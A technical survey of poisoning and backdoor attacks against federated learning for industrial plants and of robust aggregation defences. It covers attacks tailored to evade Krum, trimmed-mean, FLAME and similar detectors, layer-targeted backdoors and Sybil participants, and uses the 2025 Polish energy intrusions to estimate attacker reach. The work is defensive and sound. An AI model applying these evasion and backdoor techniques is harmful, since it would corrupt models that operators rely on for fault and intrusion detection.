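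The drawback of grouping is that one hostile update contaminates the average of its whole group. A single attacker among ten plants sends a tenth of the updates but contaminates a fifth of the averages if the server groups the updates in pairs. Malkani points out that the number of groups must be more than twice the number of attackers. Four plants make only two pairs, which is too few for even one attacker, and six plants make three pairs, just enough for one.

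Bucketing also wouldn't preserve the signal from the rare bearing fault. The pair containing the unusual plant would average 2.5, the other four pairs would average 0, and the median would still be 0.

Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, criticise bucketing because an unlucky shuffle can spread the attackers across many groups. Their alternative, *nearest-neighbour mixing*, replaces each update with the average of the $n-f$ updates closest to it, including itself, before the server applies a robust rule. They tested it on images of handwritten digits, with each digit divided extremely unevenly among 17 participants, four of them hostile. The table gives the accuracy under whichever of five attacks did the most damage. Without attackers, plain averaging reached 98.0%.

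| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With nearest-neighbour mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2% | 36.1% | 70.1% |
| Geometric median | 57.9% | 39.8% | 75.3% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19.5% | 42.8% | 75.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5% | 42.8% | 79.0% |

Mixing was clearly better in the worst case, although the best result was 19 points below the accuracy without attackers. The server has to compare every pair of updates, which takes little computation for ten plants.

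The proof is less useful for a federation of that size. It measures a rule by a coefficient $\kappa$, which limits the rule's squared error relative to the spread among honest updates, and shows that mixing changes this to at most

$$\kappa' \le \frac{8f}{n-f}(\kappa+1).$$

With one attacker among 100 sites, the factor in front is 0.08, which is a big improvement. With one attacker among ten, it is 0.89, so the proof guarantees an improvement only if $\kappa$ was already above 8.

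Mixing also loses the rare fault. For the plant that sent +5, the nine nearest updates are its own and eight zeros, which average to 0.56. For each of the other nine plants, the nine nearest updates are all zeros, so the median remains 0.

*Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026) describes a newer rule that stops increasing the penalty on an update's distance beyond a cut-off, so updates further away don't affect the result. This avoids a bias in centred clipping, where distant updates still affect the result. The rule's error is of the smallest order that theory allows when data differ between participants. But the rule also ignores an honest plant's update if it lies beyond the cut-off.

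### Grouping plants and keeping layers private

Another approach is to train separate models for groups of similar plants, as Li and colleagues did with Danish wind turbines. Honest updates within a group should be closer together, so an attack stands out more. But splitting ten plants into three groups leaves only three or four in each, too few for Krum's guarantee. Each group's model also no longer learns from faults seen in the other groups.

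Software may also fail to find the groups. Mitra and colleagues tried a method that groups engine operators by the similarity of their updates. Two of their four operators had a type of fault that the other two lacked, yet in each of three runs the method put all four in one group after the first few rounds. They think the operators' private output layers had already absorbed most of the differences. They also tried giving more weight to operators with more fault records, which could favour rare faults. In their single run, this slightly increased the error, from 17.95 cycles to 18.24. It would also let an attacker gain more weight by inventing fault records.

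Thein, Shiraishi and Morii (2024), in *Personalized federated learning-based intrusion detection system*, combined private output layers with a detector for poisoned models. They found that existing robust rules became less effective against poisoned participants as participants' data grew more different. Their server first averages all the models. They assume that a successful attack pulls this average towards the poisoned models, so the server treats the models least similar to the average as clean and gives more weight to models that resemble them. The method made attacks less successful in their tests, and it needs no root set. However, the assumption could fail when an attack is weak. If nine honest plants still dominate the average, the model least similar to it may belong to the attacker, or to an honest plant with unusual machines.

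Some methods are designed to keep sites that the shared model serves badly. *FUSE* (2026) compares its screening with a filter that rejects updates by their size. The size filter rejected 22% to 36% of the updates from the honest participants with the highest losses, and nearly 92% under the worst attack. FUSE rejected at most 9.7% of these honest updates, while removing 86% to 99.8% of the Byzantine ones. This doesn't contradict the lower bound, which concerns the worst case, where a Byzantine update looks exactly like an honest one.

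### Ten simulated oilfield sites

In *PVBRF-ID*, Aljumaily, Allami and colleagues (2026) measured the conflict on industrial network traffic. Their shared model detects intrusions at simulated oilfield sites, such as wellheads, gathering stations and stretches of pipeline. The traffic comes from Edge-IIoTset, a public dataset for industrial devices. They used about 223,000 records in 15 classes, one for normal traffic and 14 for types of attack.

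They divided most of the records unevenly among ten sites. The smallest site had about 6,600 records and the largest 38,500, and between 14% and 95% of a site's records were attack traffic. They trained a small neural network (2,319 parameters) for 30 rounds and repeated everything with ten random seeds, each with a different division of the data. Their main measure was macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores of all 15 classes, so a rare attack counts as much as a common one.

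Sharing helped a lot. FedAvg reached a macro-F1 of 0.706, compared with an average of 0.536 for models trained at one site and 0.716 for a model trained on pooled data. Detection of attacks in which an intruder secretly relays messages between two devices rose from 73% at one example site to 100%, and detection of password attacks rose from 38% to 61%. However, detection of one database attack fell from 60% to 49%.

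Some of the sites then became attackers. The *adaptive* attacker in the table knew how the study's own defence worked and sent updates designed to only just pass its checks.

| Rule | No attack | Two sites reverse and enlarge their updates | Two adaptive attackers | Three adaptive attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 0.706 | 0.091 | 0.393 | 0.046 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.690 | 0.650 | 0.649 | 0.597 |
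| Multi-Krum | 0.690 | 0.686 | 0.683 | 0.693 |
| Aljumaily and colleagues' defence | 0.708 | 0.696 | 0.645 | 0.571 |
| The same with clipping | 0.697 | 0.688 | 0.665 | 0.641 |

Multi-Krum did best against three attackers, scoring about the same as without an attack. Here it averaged the seven updates closest to their neighbours and discarded the other three.

That comparison favours multi-Krum, as Aljumaily and colleagues acknowledge. They designed the adaptive attack to get past their own defence, not a rule that compares sites' updates with each other. The attacker's updates were probably easy for multi-Krum to spot, because they were about 3.3 times as long as an update computed on the server's root set, while a typical honest update was only 1.2 times as long. An attacker who knew that the server used multi-Krum would have sent updates closer to those from the honest sites.

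Multi-Krum also accepted updates from unusual sites less often. Without any attack, it accepted updates from the most typical third of sites 93.5% of the time, but from the most atypical third only 40.7% of the time. The atypical sites were those whose traffic mix differed most from the root set. Aljumaily and colleagues say these sites carry the rare attack classes that the federation most needs.

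Yet macro-F1 was only 0.016 lower than with FedAvg, likely for two reasons. The neglected sites were still included in about two rounds out of five, and the random division usually spread each class over several sites, so an excluded site's data were rarely unique. The study therefore probably understates how much performance would drop on a fault that only one plant has seen.

### Looser checks against a root set

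Like FLTrust, the defence that Aljumaily and colleagues propose compares each site's update with a reference computed on a root set, here 1,500 records, rather than with other sites' updates. It rejects updates that are too long or point too far from the reference. It keeps updates private by splitting each one between two servers and revealing to them only whether the update passed. The servers also publish cryptographic commitments that let each site verify that the total includes its accepted update.

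Without the privacy protection, Aljumaily and colleagues could use a site's updates to name its most over-represented traffic class within three guesses 70% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. An oil company's unprotected updates could therefore reveal which attacks each site experiences.

How often the defence accepts updates from atypical sites depends on its length limit. With a limit of 3.5 times the reference length, it accepted 99.6% of updates from the most atypical sites and 99.2% from the most typical. With a limit of 1.5 times, these rates fell to 33.7% and 82.4%, so it rejected updates from atypical sites even more often than multi-Krum did. Requiring updates to point at least slightly in the same direction as the reference gave better protection against the adaptive attacker, but it rejected 16.5% of honest updates when there was no attack, compared with 0.9% for the looser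 direction test.

The root set was essential. Aljumaily and colleagues also tried using the previous combined update as the reference, so that the operator would not have to collect trusted data. Two adaptive attackers steered that reference until the servers rejected 85% of honest updates, and macro-F1 fell to 0.012, far below FedAvg's score under the same attack. Even without an attack, this version rejected 21% of honest updates.

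The scheme sends 1.72 megabytes per round for all ten sites, about 19 times as much as FedAvg. That is manageable for such a tiny model, except perhaps over a satellite or radio link to a remote wellhead. A model with 500,000 parameters would require about a third of a gigabyte per round. Aljumaily and colleagues simulated the secure comparison and clipping steps instead of building the cryptography for them, so the real traffic could differ.

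### The backdoor results reverse the ranking

In one attack, two of the ten sites planted a backdoor that makes the model classify attack traffic as normal when it carries a trigger. The backdoor worked every time against both FedAvg and the root-set defence without clipping. It got past the latter because the malicious updates were short and pointed in much the same direction as the reference. Adding clipping barely helped. Checks loose enough to accept updates from unusual honest sites also accepted the backdoor updates.

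The trimmed mean did best, with an attack success rate of 5.4%. Multi-Krum's average of 40.1% is misleading, because the backdoor worked about 100% of the time in five runs and almost never in the other five. In the turbofan tests by Mitra and colleagues, however, Krum did better than the trimmed mean, at 6.4% compared with 49.8%.

The choice of trigger may explain part of the difference. Aljumaily and colleagues put their trigger on the three measurements that were least informative about the type of traffic. Training at honest sites should barely change the parameters attached to these measurements, so the honest values should be close together and the trimmed mean can remove the attackers' values as extremes. The turbofan trigger used a temperature sensor that is very informative about engine faults. Honest operators also adjust the parameters attached to that sensor, and by different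 amounts, which makes an attacker's values harder to distinguish from honest ones.

The number of sites probably matters too. The oilfield server removed the three highest and three lowest values of each parameter, more than enough for two attackers, and still had four left to average. With four engine operators, the server could remove only the highest and lowest values. The trimmed mean did better with six operators.

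Krum and multi-Krum are also different defences, despite their similar names. An attacker gets past Krum only by sending the most central update, whereas getting past multi-Krum here only required not being among the three least central. If both attackers got in, they made up two sevenths of the average, or 29%, compared with 20% under FedAvg if all sites had equal weight. Blanchard and colleagues' proof doesn't cover this setting, because with ten sites and three expected attackers it holds only if the server keeps a single update.

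This could also explain why the runs split so evenly. Each seed divided the data among the sites differently, so the attackers' sites would sometimes have had typical traffic and sometimes not. Multi-Krum accepted updates from typical sites in nearly every round, which would let the backdoor build up, but often rejected those from atypical sites. Aljumaily and colleagues don't report which runs had typical attackers, so this is a guess, but another of their results supports it. When the attackers tripled the size of their updates, the backdoor's success rate against multi-Krum fell from 40.1% to 0.4%, presumably because the larger updates stood out.

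## Can poisoned updates that look ordinary pass a robust rule?

The oilfield attackers were detected because they tripled the size of their backdoor updates. An attacker who knows that the server looks for outliers can instead keep every update within the range of the honest ones.

Honest updates vary, so a poisoned update can usually look ordinary and still shift the result somewhat. Suppose nine honest plants want to change a parameter by 0.6, 0.7 and so on up to 1.4, an average of 1.0. A tenth plant sends a poisoned value of 0.65, which doesn't stand out because one honest plant sent a lower value. The trimmed mean removes 0.6 and 1.4 and averages the rest, which gives 0.956. FedAvg would have given 0.965, so the robust rule does slightly worse here. If the tenth plant had sent −100, FedAvg would have given −9.1, but the trimmed mean would have given 0.95, only slightly lower than it gave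 with 0.65.

The trimmed mean therefore limits the damage in any one round, but errors can add up over many rounds. An error of 0.044 in the same direction each round adds up to 4.4 over 100 rounds, while errors in random directions would mostly cancel and typically leave about 0.44. Updates from honest plants pull the parameter back only if the drift makes the model worse on those plants' own data, and training then settles somewhat off the right value. These updates do little to correct a backdoor, because honest plants' data don't contain the trigger.

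### A small bias can do more harm under a robust rule

*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) showed that attackers can get poisoned updates past robust rules with small changes, though early research on these rules had assumed that large ones were needed. The attack worked even when all participants drew their data from one common pool, the case that suits robust rules best. The attackers saw only their own data, which they used to estimate how much honest updates vary. They then all shifted their parameters by the same modest amount.

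In one test on a model that classified small colour images, about a fifth of the 51 participants were hostile and shifted every parameter by one standard deviation. The model's accuracy was 59.6% without an attack. The attack cut that by 28% of its value under plain averaging, 45% under the trimmed mean and 66% under Krum. Averaging diluted the false updates with all the honest ones, whereas the robust rules discarded some honest updates, which gave the remaining false ones more weight. Krum did worst because it adopts a single update, and a false update that is slightly off in every parameter can lie closer to the others than an honest one that is far off in a few.

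The backdoor results were similar. With 12 hostile participants and a much smaller shift, the backdoor worked on 80.7% of triggered images under the trimmed mean and 95.1% under Krum, but on only 7.3% under averaging. Averaging is still not a defence, because a single enormous update would defeat it, and the backdoor worked every time under averaging when Baruch and colleagues used a larger shift on handwritten digits.

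A lone attacker in a small federation can deviate less from the average. To set the median, attackers need enough honest values further out than their own that the two groups together form a majority. If 24 of 50 participants are hostile, two such honest values are enough, and the attackers can go 1.75 standard deviations from the average. By the same formula, one attacker among ten plants needs five honest plants further out and so cannot deviate, while two attackers can go about a quarter of a standard deviation. One plant can still shift the median slightly, from 1.0 to 0.95 in the example above.

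### Attacks designed for a known rule

Baruch and colleagues used the same attack against every rule. *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2019) instead tailors the attack to the server's rule by treating it as an optimisation problem. These attacks substantially raised the error of models trained with four robust methods. The paper also tests two defences against them. One worked in some cases, but neither was good enough in all of them.

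Attacks of this kind choose the most damaging update for the current round. According to *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (2024), their effects partly cancel between rounds, like the random errors in the example. The attack proposed in the paper keeps a consistent direction across rounds, so its effects add up.

Other attackers may want to lower a model's accuracy to a chosen level rather than do as much damage as possible. In *Performance Guaranteed Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this with a technique from control engineering. In every round, the attacker compares the shared model with a deliberately mediocre one and adjusts its poisoned updates accordingly. They suggest that a company could use this to weaken a competitor's product without breaking it.

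In their tests, five of 50 participants were hostile. These five didn't know which aggregation rule the server used, so they estimated its effect from how the shared model responded. When they aimed for 60% accuracy on colour images, they missed by an average of 1.3 percentage points, or 2.18% of the target, across plain averaging and eight defences. Over all the targets and datasets, the average miss was between 1.6% and 7.4% of the target. A vendor could easily blame a loss of a few points on worn sensors or a difficult new customer.

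Pan and colleagues also prove that the attack reaches its target, but their proof only covers rules whose combined update responds smoothly to changes in the attacker's update. It doesn't cover Multi-Krum, because a tiny change in one update can alter which updates Multi-Krum selects. The evidence for the attack against rules like this is experimental.

### A backdoor in a few layers

A backdoor may depend on only a few of a neural network's layers. If the attacker changes only those layers, the rest of the update can look ordinary.

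If a model has a million parameters and honest updates vary independently in each with a variance of 1, the squared distance between two honest updates is about 2 million. Shifting 10,000 parameters by three standard deviations adds 90,000, less than 5%. A rule that compares whole updates, such as Krum, would barely register the difference.

In *Exploiting Layer-Specific Vulnerabilities to Backdoor Attack in Federated Learning*, Foroughi, Rastegar and colleagues (2026) tested such an attack with 100 participants, ten of them hostile. The server drew ten participants for each round. The table compares the attack's success rate in the best run on colour images with that of an older backdoor attack that doesn't single out layers.

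| Defence | Older backdoor | Backdoor in a few layers |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 70.5% | 96.7% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 66.1% | 93.3% |
| Trimmed mean | 67.5% | 95.6% |
| Multi-Krum | 4.0% | 92.0% |
| FLTrust | 75.8% | 95.9% |
| FLAME | 7.2% | 97.0% |

The FLAME detector groups similar updates, rejects the others and adds noise to the result. It stopped the older backdoor, but against this attack it accepted 89.5% of the hostile updates and only 58.6% of the honest ones. This is probably because the attackers filled the untouched layers with an average of honest updates. An average lies closer to the middle of the group than most of the updates that went into it, so the hostile updates looked more typical than the honest ones.

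Results from the best runs overstate how well an attack usually works. The attack also did less well on a small network that classified images of clothes, with a success rate of 75.3% against multi-Krum and 66.3% against FLAME. Foroughi and colleagues didn't use industrial data.

### Ten power-quality sites

The fullest industrial test of disguised updates concerns mains power quality. In *Targeted Adversarial Poisoning Attack Against Robust Aggregation in Federated Learning*, Zhang and Sikdar (2025) trained a shared model to sort voltage signals into five classes: normal, third harmonic, fifth harmonic, voltage dip and transient. A harmonic is a steady distortion at a multiple of the grid frequency, while a transient is a brief disturbance. They divided 9,598 signals unevenly among ten simulated sites, some of which had no examples of certain classes. The attacker wanted the model to classify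 third harmonics as transients, which would send engineers looking for the wrong cause.

Six, eight or all ten sites took part in each round. The server used either the trimmed mean or a new *length rule*, which treats each site's parameters as one vector, discards the longest and shortest vectors, and averages the rest. With the length rule and no attack, the model classified every test signal correctly.

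Zhang and Sikdar compared three attacks, each of which lasted 100 rounds:

- PoisonGAN, an earlier attack, trains on artificial examples of the targeted class and enlarges the resulting update.
- Their own attack, TAPA, uses artificial examples of every class, so that the hostile model still gets the other four right. It also keeps the model's length close to that of an honest one.
- The third is the 2019 attack on robust rules, adapted to the same goal. It needs at least two hostile sites.

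A single hostile site using TAPA got past the length rule in more than 70% of rounds, but this never caused the shared model to misclassify a third harmonic. With two hostile sites, the model eventually classified all third harmonics as transients, while its accuracy on the other classes averaged over 99%. The table shows the share of third harmonics misclassified as transients, averaged over the 100 rounds, with six sites per round.

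| Rule | Hostile sites | TAPA | Adapted 2019 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length rule | 2 | 77.4% | Failed |
| Length rule | 3 | About as high or higher | 80.7% |
| Trimmed mean | 2 | 19.9% | Failed |
| Trimmed mean | 3 | 55.7% | 87.9% |

PoisonGAN succeeded in only one setting, against the length rule with three hostile sites and six sites per round. Even then, the attack was crude, because the model began to classify almost everything as a transient.

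The trimmed mean resisted TAPA better than the length rule, and TAPA failed completely against it when all ten sites took part. But the adapted 2019 attack beat TAPA against the trimmed mean in most settings. Each attack did best against the kind of rule it was designed for. TAPA matches the one quantity that the length rule checks, while the 2019 attack stays within the range of values that a trimmed mean keeps. A vendor that chose the trimmed mean because it stops TAPA could still be vulnerable to the 2019 attack.

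These attacks make the model misclassify third harmonics whether or not a trigger is present, so they are not backdoors, and a test that reports accuracy for each class would expose the problem immediately. Overall accuracy is less informative, since it still averaged 85% to 90% when TAPA was used against the length rule.

### One hostile site or two?

The study's most useful result for a plant is that one hostile site had no effect while two had a strong effect, but part of this comparison is uncertain. When only some of the sites took part in a round, Zhang and Sikdar fixed the number of hostile ones at the expected number, rounded to a whole number. With six of ten sites per round, the expected number is 0.6 for one hostile site and 1.2 for two. Both round to one, so each round would include one hostile site in either case.

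A lone hostile site was therefore in every round, whereas a fair draw would have included it in only 60% of them. When there were two hostile sites, they shared one reserved place. If the second could also be drawn for one of the five open places, it would have joined the first in about 56% of rounds. Zhang and Sikdar don't make clear whether it could. If not, both tests had exactly one hostile site per round, and their results can't have differed because of the number of attackers.

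The tests with all ten sites avoid this problem because every site took part in each round. One hostile site still had no effect, and two still succeeded, though less strongly than with six sites per round. The length rule discards two sites and leaves eight, so two hostile sites make up a quarter of the average. With six sites per round, a lone attacker also makes up a quarter when it gets through, but it did so only 73% of the time, so its average share was about 18%. The attack may therefore need roughly a fifth to a quarter of the average to succeed.

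That threshold probably applies only to classes that honest sites know well. The other sites had correctly labelled examples of third harmonics and corrected the model in every round. There may be no such correction for a rare fault or a backdoor. In the turbofan tests, one operator out of four got a backdoor past the median about half the time.

### Power lines, steel and textures

In *PoiCGAN*, Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026) ran tests on photographs of power-line faults, steel surface defects and material textures. They assumed that the attacker controls eight of 20 sites and knows the server's defence. In the main tests, the hostile sites trained only on artificial images of one class labelled as another and did not enlarge their updates, so the experiment mainly tests data poisoning.

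Without a defence, the model gave the attacker's answer for an average of 84.0% of images in the targeted class. Liu and colleagues then tried three defences, including RLR, which adjusts the step the server takes according to the direction and size of the updates:

| Images | Defence | Simple relabelling | Artificial images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | Krum | 15.0% | 75.0% |
| Steel defects | RLR | 25.0% | 70.0% |
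| Power-line faults | FLAME | 8.7% | 56.5% |

The defences mostly stopped simple relabelling but not the artificial images, which an intruder could plant without controlling the training software.

The conditions favoured the attacker, however. Ten sites took part in each round, and if four were hostile, Krum's guarantee would have required at least eleven sites. Each defence faced the attack on only one dataset, so we can't tell from the table which is best. The numbers are also rough, since 56.5% is probably 13 of 23 test images. On the steel defects, ordinary accuracy was 77.3% under attack, compared with 94.4% for a model trained with no attack and no defence. An inspection team should notice a drop that large.

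### What the newer detectors have faced

Defenders reply that an update can't both look harmless and do harm. Shome and Eiers (2026) make this argument for their detector, CRAFT, in *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning*. Federations often compress updates to save bandwidth, which loses a little detail. With CRAFT, the server compresses each update again and measures what changes, such as its direction and the number of values close to zero. The server then gives less weight to updates whose measurements differ from those of the majority. A very small false change might escape notice, but Shome and Eiers expect it to do little damage.

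In Shome and Eiers's tests, nine of 25 participants were hostile. CRAFT gave the most accurate model in seven of 18 combinations of attack and dataset, and was within 1.7 percentage points of the best method in the other 11. That is a good result for a defence that doesn't need to know the number of attackers. But Shome and Eiers gave all participants similar data and excluded backdoors, where a small change does the most harm. Their argument also covers only single rounds, and a consistent bias can do damage over many. They assume that attackers can coordinate and see the current shared model, but don't say whether attackers know about the compression check.

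For industrial intrusion detection, Phan, Nghi and colleagues (2026), in *PenTiDef*, group submitted models by comparing the signals in each model's second-to-last layer. They tested this on two network-traffic datasets, including the one from the oilfield study, with two, four or eight hostile sites among 20. They report better detection than two earlier detectors of the same type. The attacks included relabelling, enlarged updates, a backdoor and two attacks designed to fool Krum and the median. Phan and colleagues use neither of those rules, so the last two attacks were not designed against the defence being tested. Training also lasted only ten rounds, which gave a slow bias little time to build up.

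*FedSurrogate* (2026) defends against backdoors in a few layers. The server finds the layers where the sites' updates differ most in direction and searches for suspicious groups of updates only there. In the example with a million parameters, this would stop the other 990,000 from masking the shift. If the server confirms that an update is malicious, it replaces those layers with the ones from a similar honest site and keeps the rest. A second check is meant to clear honest updates that the search flagged by mistake, which matters for plants with unusual faults.

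A detector that stops existing attacks may still fail against one designed to evade it. In tests by Foroughi and colleagues, FLAME went from 7.2% to 97.0%. The oilfield study did include attackers who knew its defence. Testing against such attackers is more useful to a vendor than testing against many older attacks.

An industrial server can also watch the same sites over many rounds. Suppose a hostile plant biases a parameter by half a standard deviation each round. Ordinary variation hides this in a single round. Over 100 rounds, the bias adds up to 50 standard deviations, while independent random variation would typically add up to only ten, so the server could detect it easily. But an honest plant with unusual machines also differs from the others in the same direction round after round, so the server can't tell from a steady difference alone whether an intruder or the machines caused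 it.

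## How many sites could one attacker control?

The trimmed mean and Krum are only guaranteed to work against up to $f$ hostile sites, where $f$ is the number the operator has allowed for. The operator can't determine the right $f$ from the updates. It depends on how hard the sites are to break into and whether an intrusion that works at one also works at the others.

Researchers often run tests in which a fifth or more of the participants are hostile. Two critical re-evaluations call such proportions unrealistic. Their argument is strong for phones, but much of it depends on conditions that don't hold for plants.

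### Why a federation of phones is hard to poison

In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) considered what a large attack on Google's phone keyboard would take. About a billion phones have the keyboard, so controlling a quarter of them would take 250 million phones. At their estimate of $25 per phone, the hardware alone would cost more than $6 billion. They think an attacker could realistically falsify the data on up to 0.1% of phones, but control the training software on only up to 0.01%, because controlling the software requires breaking into the phone itself.

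The server also draws only a few phones for each round. In one simulation, it drew 50 of 34,000 participants. If 0.01% of all participants are hostile, or about three, the server draws one of them roughly once in 230 rounds, or about twice in a 500-round training run.

With robust aggregation rules, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point in most settings, even when 1% of participants were hostile. Norm clipping protected the model about as well as multi-Krum or the trimmed mean. In a 5,000-round run with 0.1% of participants hostile, accuracy did not fall with multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, and it fell by less than five percentage points with norm clipping.

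Shejwalkar and colleagues also conclude that plain averaging is robust in practice, but this is partly because they recorded the best accuracy the model reached in any round. Under plain averaging, their attacker sends an enormous update that stops all further learning the first time the server selects the attacker. A model that reached 80% in round 300 and collapsed in round 301 would still score 80%. In a federation of ten plants, the attacker would take part from the first round.

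In *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion about backdoors. They simulated 100 participants, 1% to 10% of them hostile, and the server drew ten at random for each round. The attackers couldn't enlarge their updates or see those of honest participants. Participants had different data, some had slow devices, and some lost their connection before sending an update.

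Under these conditions, six known backdoor attacks became much less reliable. On one tabular dataset, one attack kept working while three others had little success. On another, an attack succeeded at one particular share of hostile participants, but the model's ordinary accuracy also collapsed, which an operator would notice. Several attacks still worked well on images and text. The server used FedAvg with no defence, so the conditions alone weakened the attacks.

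Chen and colleagues illustrate the effect of random drawing with a calculation. An attacker who wants at least four hostile participants in a given round, with 99% probability, must control 71 of the 100. (Their figure allows the server to draw the same participant twice. If it always draws ten different ones, 69 are enough.)

That target is hard to reach, but a backdoor may not need it. An attacker who controls only ten of the 100 participants has at least one of them in about two thirds of all rounds. This was enough for the backdoor Foroughi and colleagues tested, which was placed in a few of the model's layers.

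### Ten plants are a different case

Random drawing doesn't protect plants, which normally take part in every round:

| | Handwriting test by Shejwalkar and colleagues | Tests by Chen and colleagues | Ten plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants per round | 50 of 34,000 | 10 of 100 | 10 of 10 |
| One participant's share of the federation | 0.003% | 1% | 10% |
| Rounds that include a given participant | 0.15% | 10% | All |
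| Chance that it is in five given rounds in a row | Practically zero | 0.001% | Certain |

An attacker needs four plants, not 71, to have four hostile sites in every round. Controlling even one plant gives the attacker 100 times the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues thought realistic for data poisoning, and 1,000 times the share they thought realistic for update poisoning.

Some points from the re-evaluations still apply. Data also differs between plants, which can make an attack erratic, as it may have done with the oilfield backdoor. But an operator can't count on these differences for protection, because they also weaken the defences.

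Shejwalkar and colleagues separately studied federations of organisations such as banks and hospitals. They simulated 50 organisations, each with data from many users, and let some users submit false labels. The false labels had no effect on the model's accuracy, even with plain averaging. In their illustration, 50 compromised users all belong to one organisation, which is 2% of the federation.

This is good evidence that crude data poisoning does little harm in a federation of 50 plants, but weaker evidence for a federation of ten. It doesn't cover backdoors or attacks on a single fault, because Shejwalkar and colleagues studied only attacks that lower overall accuracy. They acknowledge that simple relabelling can plant a backdoor despite state-of-the-art defences. An attack on one rare fault may hardly change overall accuracy.

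They didn't test update poisoning by an organisation, because they consider it impractical. An attacker would have to break into a large company with professionally maintained software and stay there for much of the training. Members that cheated on purpose would risk breach of contract or criminal charges. They argue that large data thefts are not a counterexample, because those intruders stay only briefly and steal information without changing the infrastructure.

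A contract may well stop a plant's owner from cheating, but it won't stop an intruder. Recent intruders in the energy industry have stayed for a long time and made many changes.

### Thirty wind and solar farms in one day

On 29 December 2025, one attacker sabotaged equipment at 30 or more wind and solar farms across Poland, according to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the country's national incident-response team. The farms kept generating electricity, but grid operators lost contact with them and couldn't control them remotely.

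Every affected farm used a FortiGate device as both its firewall and its entry point for remote maintenance. Each device was reachable from the internet and let users log in with only a password. CERT Polska couldn't establish exactly how the attacker got in, because the attacker reset the devices and erased their logs. Some of the devices had been vulnerable to known flaws for long periods. Companies in the industry also often reuse accounts and passwords across facilities, so one stolen password could have given access to several farms.

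Inside, the attacker found more passwords that nobody had changed since installation. One let the attacker load corrupted software onto the controllers that connect a farm to its grid operator. Others gave access to a second make of controller and to the devices that link older equipment to the network. The attack was at least partly automated and worked through each farm's devices in order of network address. Once an attacker has prepared such a program for one farm, attacking another with the same equipment takes little extra effort. The phone attacker described by Shejwalkar and colleagues lacks this advantage if each additional phone costs $25.

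The attack also showed that a small difference between sites can limit the damage. At some farms, the computers that display the substation's condition had a different administrator password from the usual one. The attacker tried to break it, failed, and left those computers undamaged.

The count of 30 covers only farms that the attacker reached, so it doesn't show what share of farms with this gateway were vulnerable. The attacker also didn't try to poison a model, but an intruder with the same access could probably have falsified readings instead of destroying the controllers. Suppose a forecasting company had trained a shared model on 100 farms, including these 30. The limit that Allouah and colleagues proved can fall to a quarter of sites when honest sites differ a lot, and 30% would then exceed it. If the company had used only 50 farms, most of them would be hostile, and no rule that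 compares sites could help.

The intrusions also lasted long enough to cover many rounds of training. At a large heat and power plant attacked on the same day, CERT Polska found signs of intruders between March and July 2025 and again late in the year, but couldn't fully confirm that they were the same people. By July they had copied the plant's entire database of user accounts. A federation that trained one round a day would finish 50 rounds, the number in the engine study, in about seven weeks.

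### From a wind farm to a heating plant

The attacker also reached a smaller heat and power plant, which supplies heat to 50,000 residents. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* traces the route back to one of the wind farms, where a mobile router connected the substation to the grid operator through a private mobile network. The attacker logged in to the router, searched that network, and found a controller at the heating plant that still had its original password. The attacker used this controller to enter the plant's control network and explored it for about a week.

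On 29 December, the attacker stopped several controllers there, which shut down a steam turbine and the plant's water treatment. The operators restored them quickly enough that no customer lost heat or power.

A federation that included both the wind farm and the heating plant would probably have counted them as independent. They made different things with different machines, and the weak point was a network that neither of them owned. Its configuration let devices at unrelated sites connect to each other, and CERT Polska found that such configurations are common in Poland. The attacker also tried to log in to the heating plant's firewall with a username associated with a company that installs remote-control systems at renewable energy sites. The attempt failed, but it suggests that the attacker expected suppliers to reuse accounts across customers.

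CISA and the US Department of Energy warned that the problem of unchanged passwords is not limited to particular manufacturers, and advised operators to make suppliers and installers change them, according to Manufacturing Business Technology's *Poland Energy Sector Cyber Incident Highlights OT and ICS Security Gaps*.

### Counting plants or counting weak points

When plants share a weakness, one attacker is far more likely to control many of them than each plant's own security record would suggest. Suppose each of ten plants has a 5% chance of a break-in during training. If the break-ins are independent, the chance that an attacker gets into five or more, enough to defeat the median, is about one in 16,000. Now suppose half of each plant's risk comes from a gateway service they all use, so there is a 2.5% chance that the attacker gets into all ten at once. Each plant's risk is still 5%,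 but the chance that the attacker gets into at least five is now about one in 40.

An operator should therefore set $f$ to at least the number of plants that the worst single intrusion would expose. If one maintenance firm has remote access to four of the ten plants, $f$ should be at least 4. Krum's guarantee would then require at least 11 plants. The trimmed mean would still run, but it would discard eight of the ten values for each parameter and average the other two.

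Another option is to give each maintenance firm one vote. If three firms look after four, three and three plants, the server could average the updates from each firm's plants and take the median of the three averages. One compromised firm could then shift the result only within the range of the other two. This wouldn't help if all three firms used the same gateway, and it would make it even harder for the model to learn about a rare fault from one plant's data.

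Many federations would first have to add a robust rule to their software. Chen and colleagues surveyed 14 platforms for federated learning and found that only three list one. IBM's platform offers Krum, while Alibaba's FedScope and the academic platform Flower offer Krum and Bulyan, which combines Krum's selection with trimming. Most of the others rely on FedAvg or similar averages. Chen and colleagues attribute the scarcity of these defences to their complexity, the computation they require and their need for extra infrastructure. Complexity and computation matter less for ten plants than for thousands of phones. The survey leaves out specialised industrial products such as Katulu's.

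### Fake plants

An attacker can also invent participants, which is called a *Sybil attack*. This tactic is well suited for use against rules such as the median and Krum, which count every site equally.

In the previous section's example, nine honest plants send changes to a parameter of 0.6, 0.7 and so on up to 1.4, and the median is 1.0. One hostile plant that sends −100 lowers the median only to 0.95. If the attacker also registers four fake plants that send the same value, the median falls to 0.75. With eight fake plants, there are as many hostile values as honest ones, so the median falls to −49.7 and the attacker can move it to any number by changing the value its plants send.

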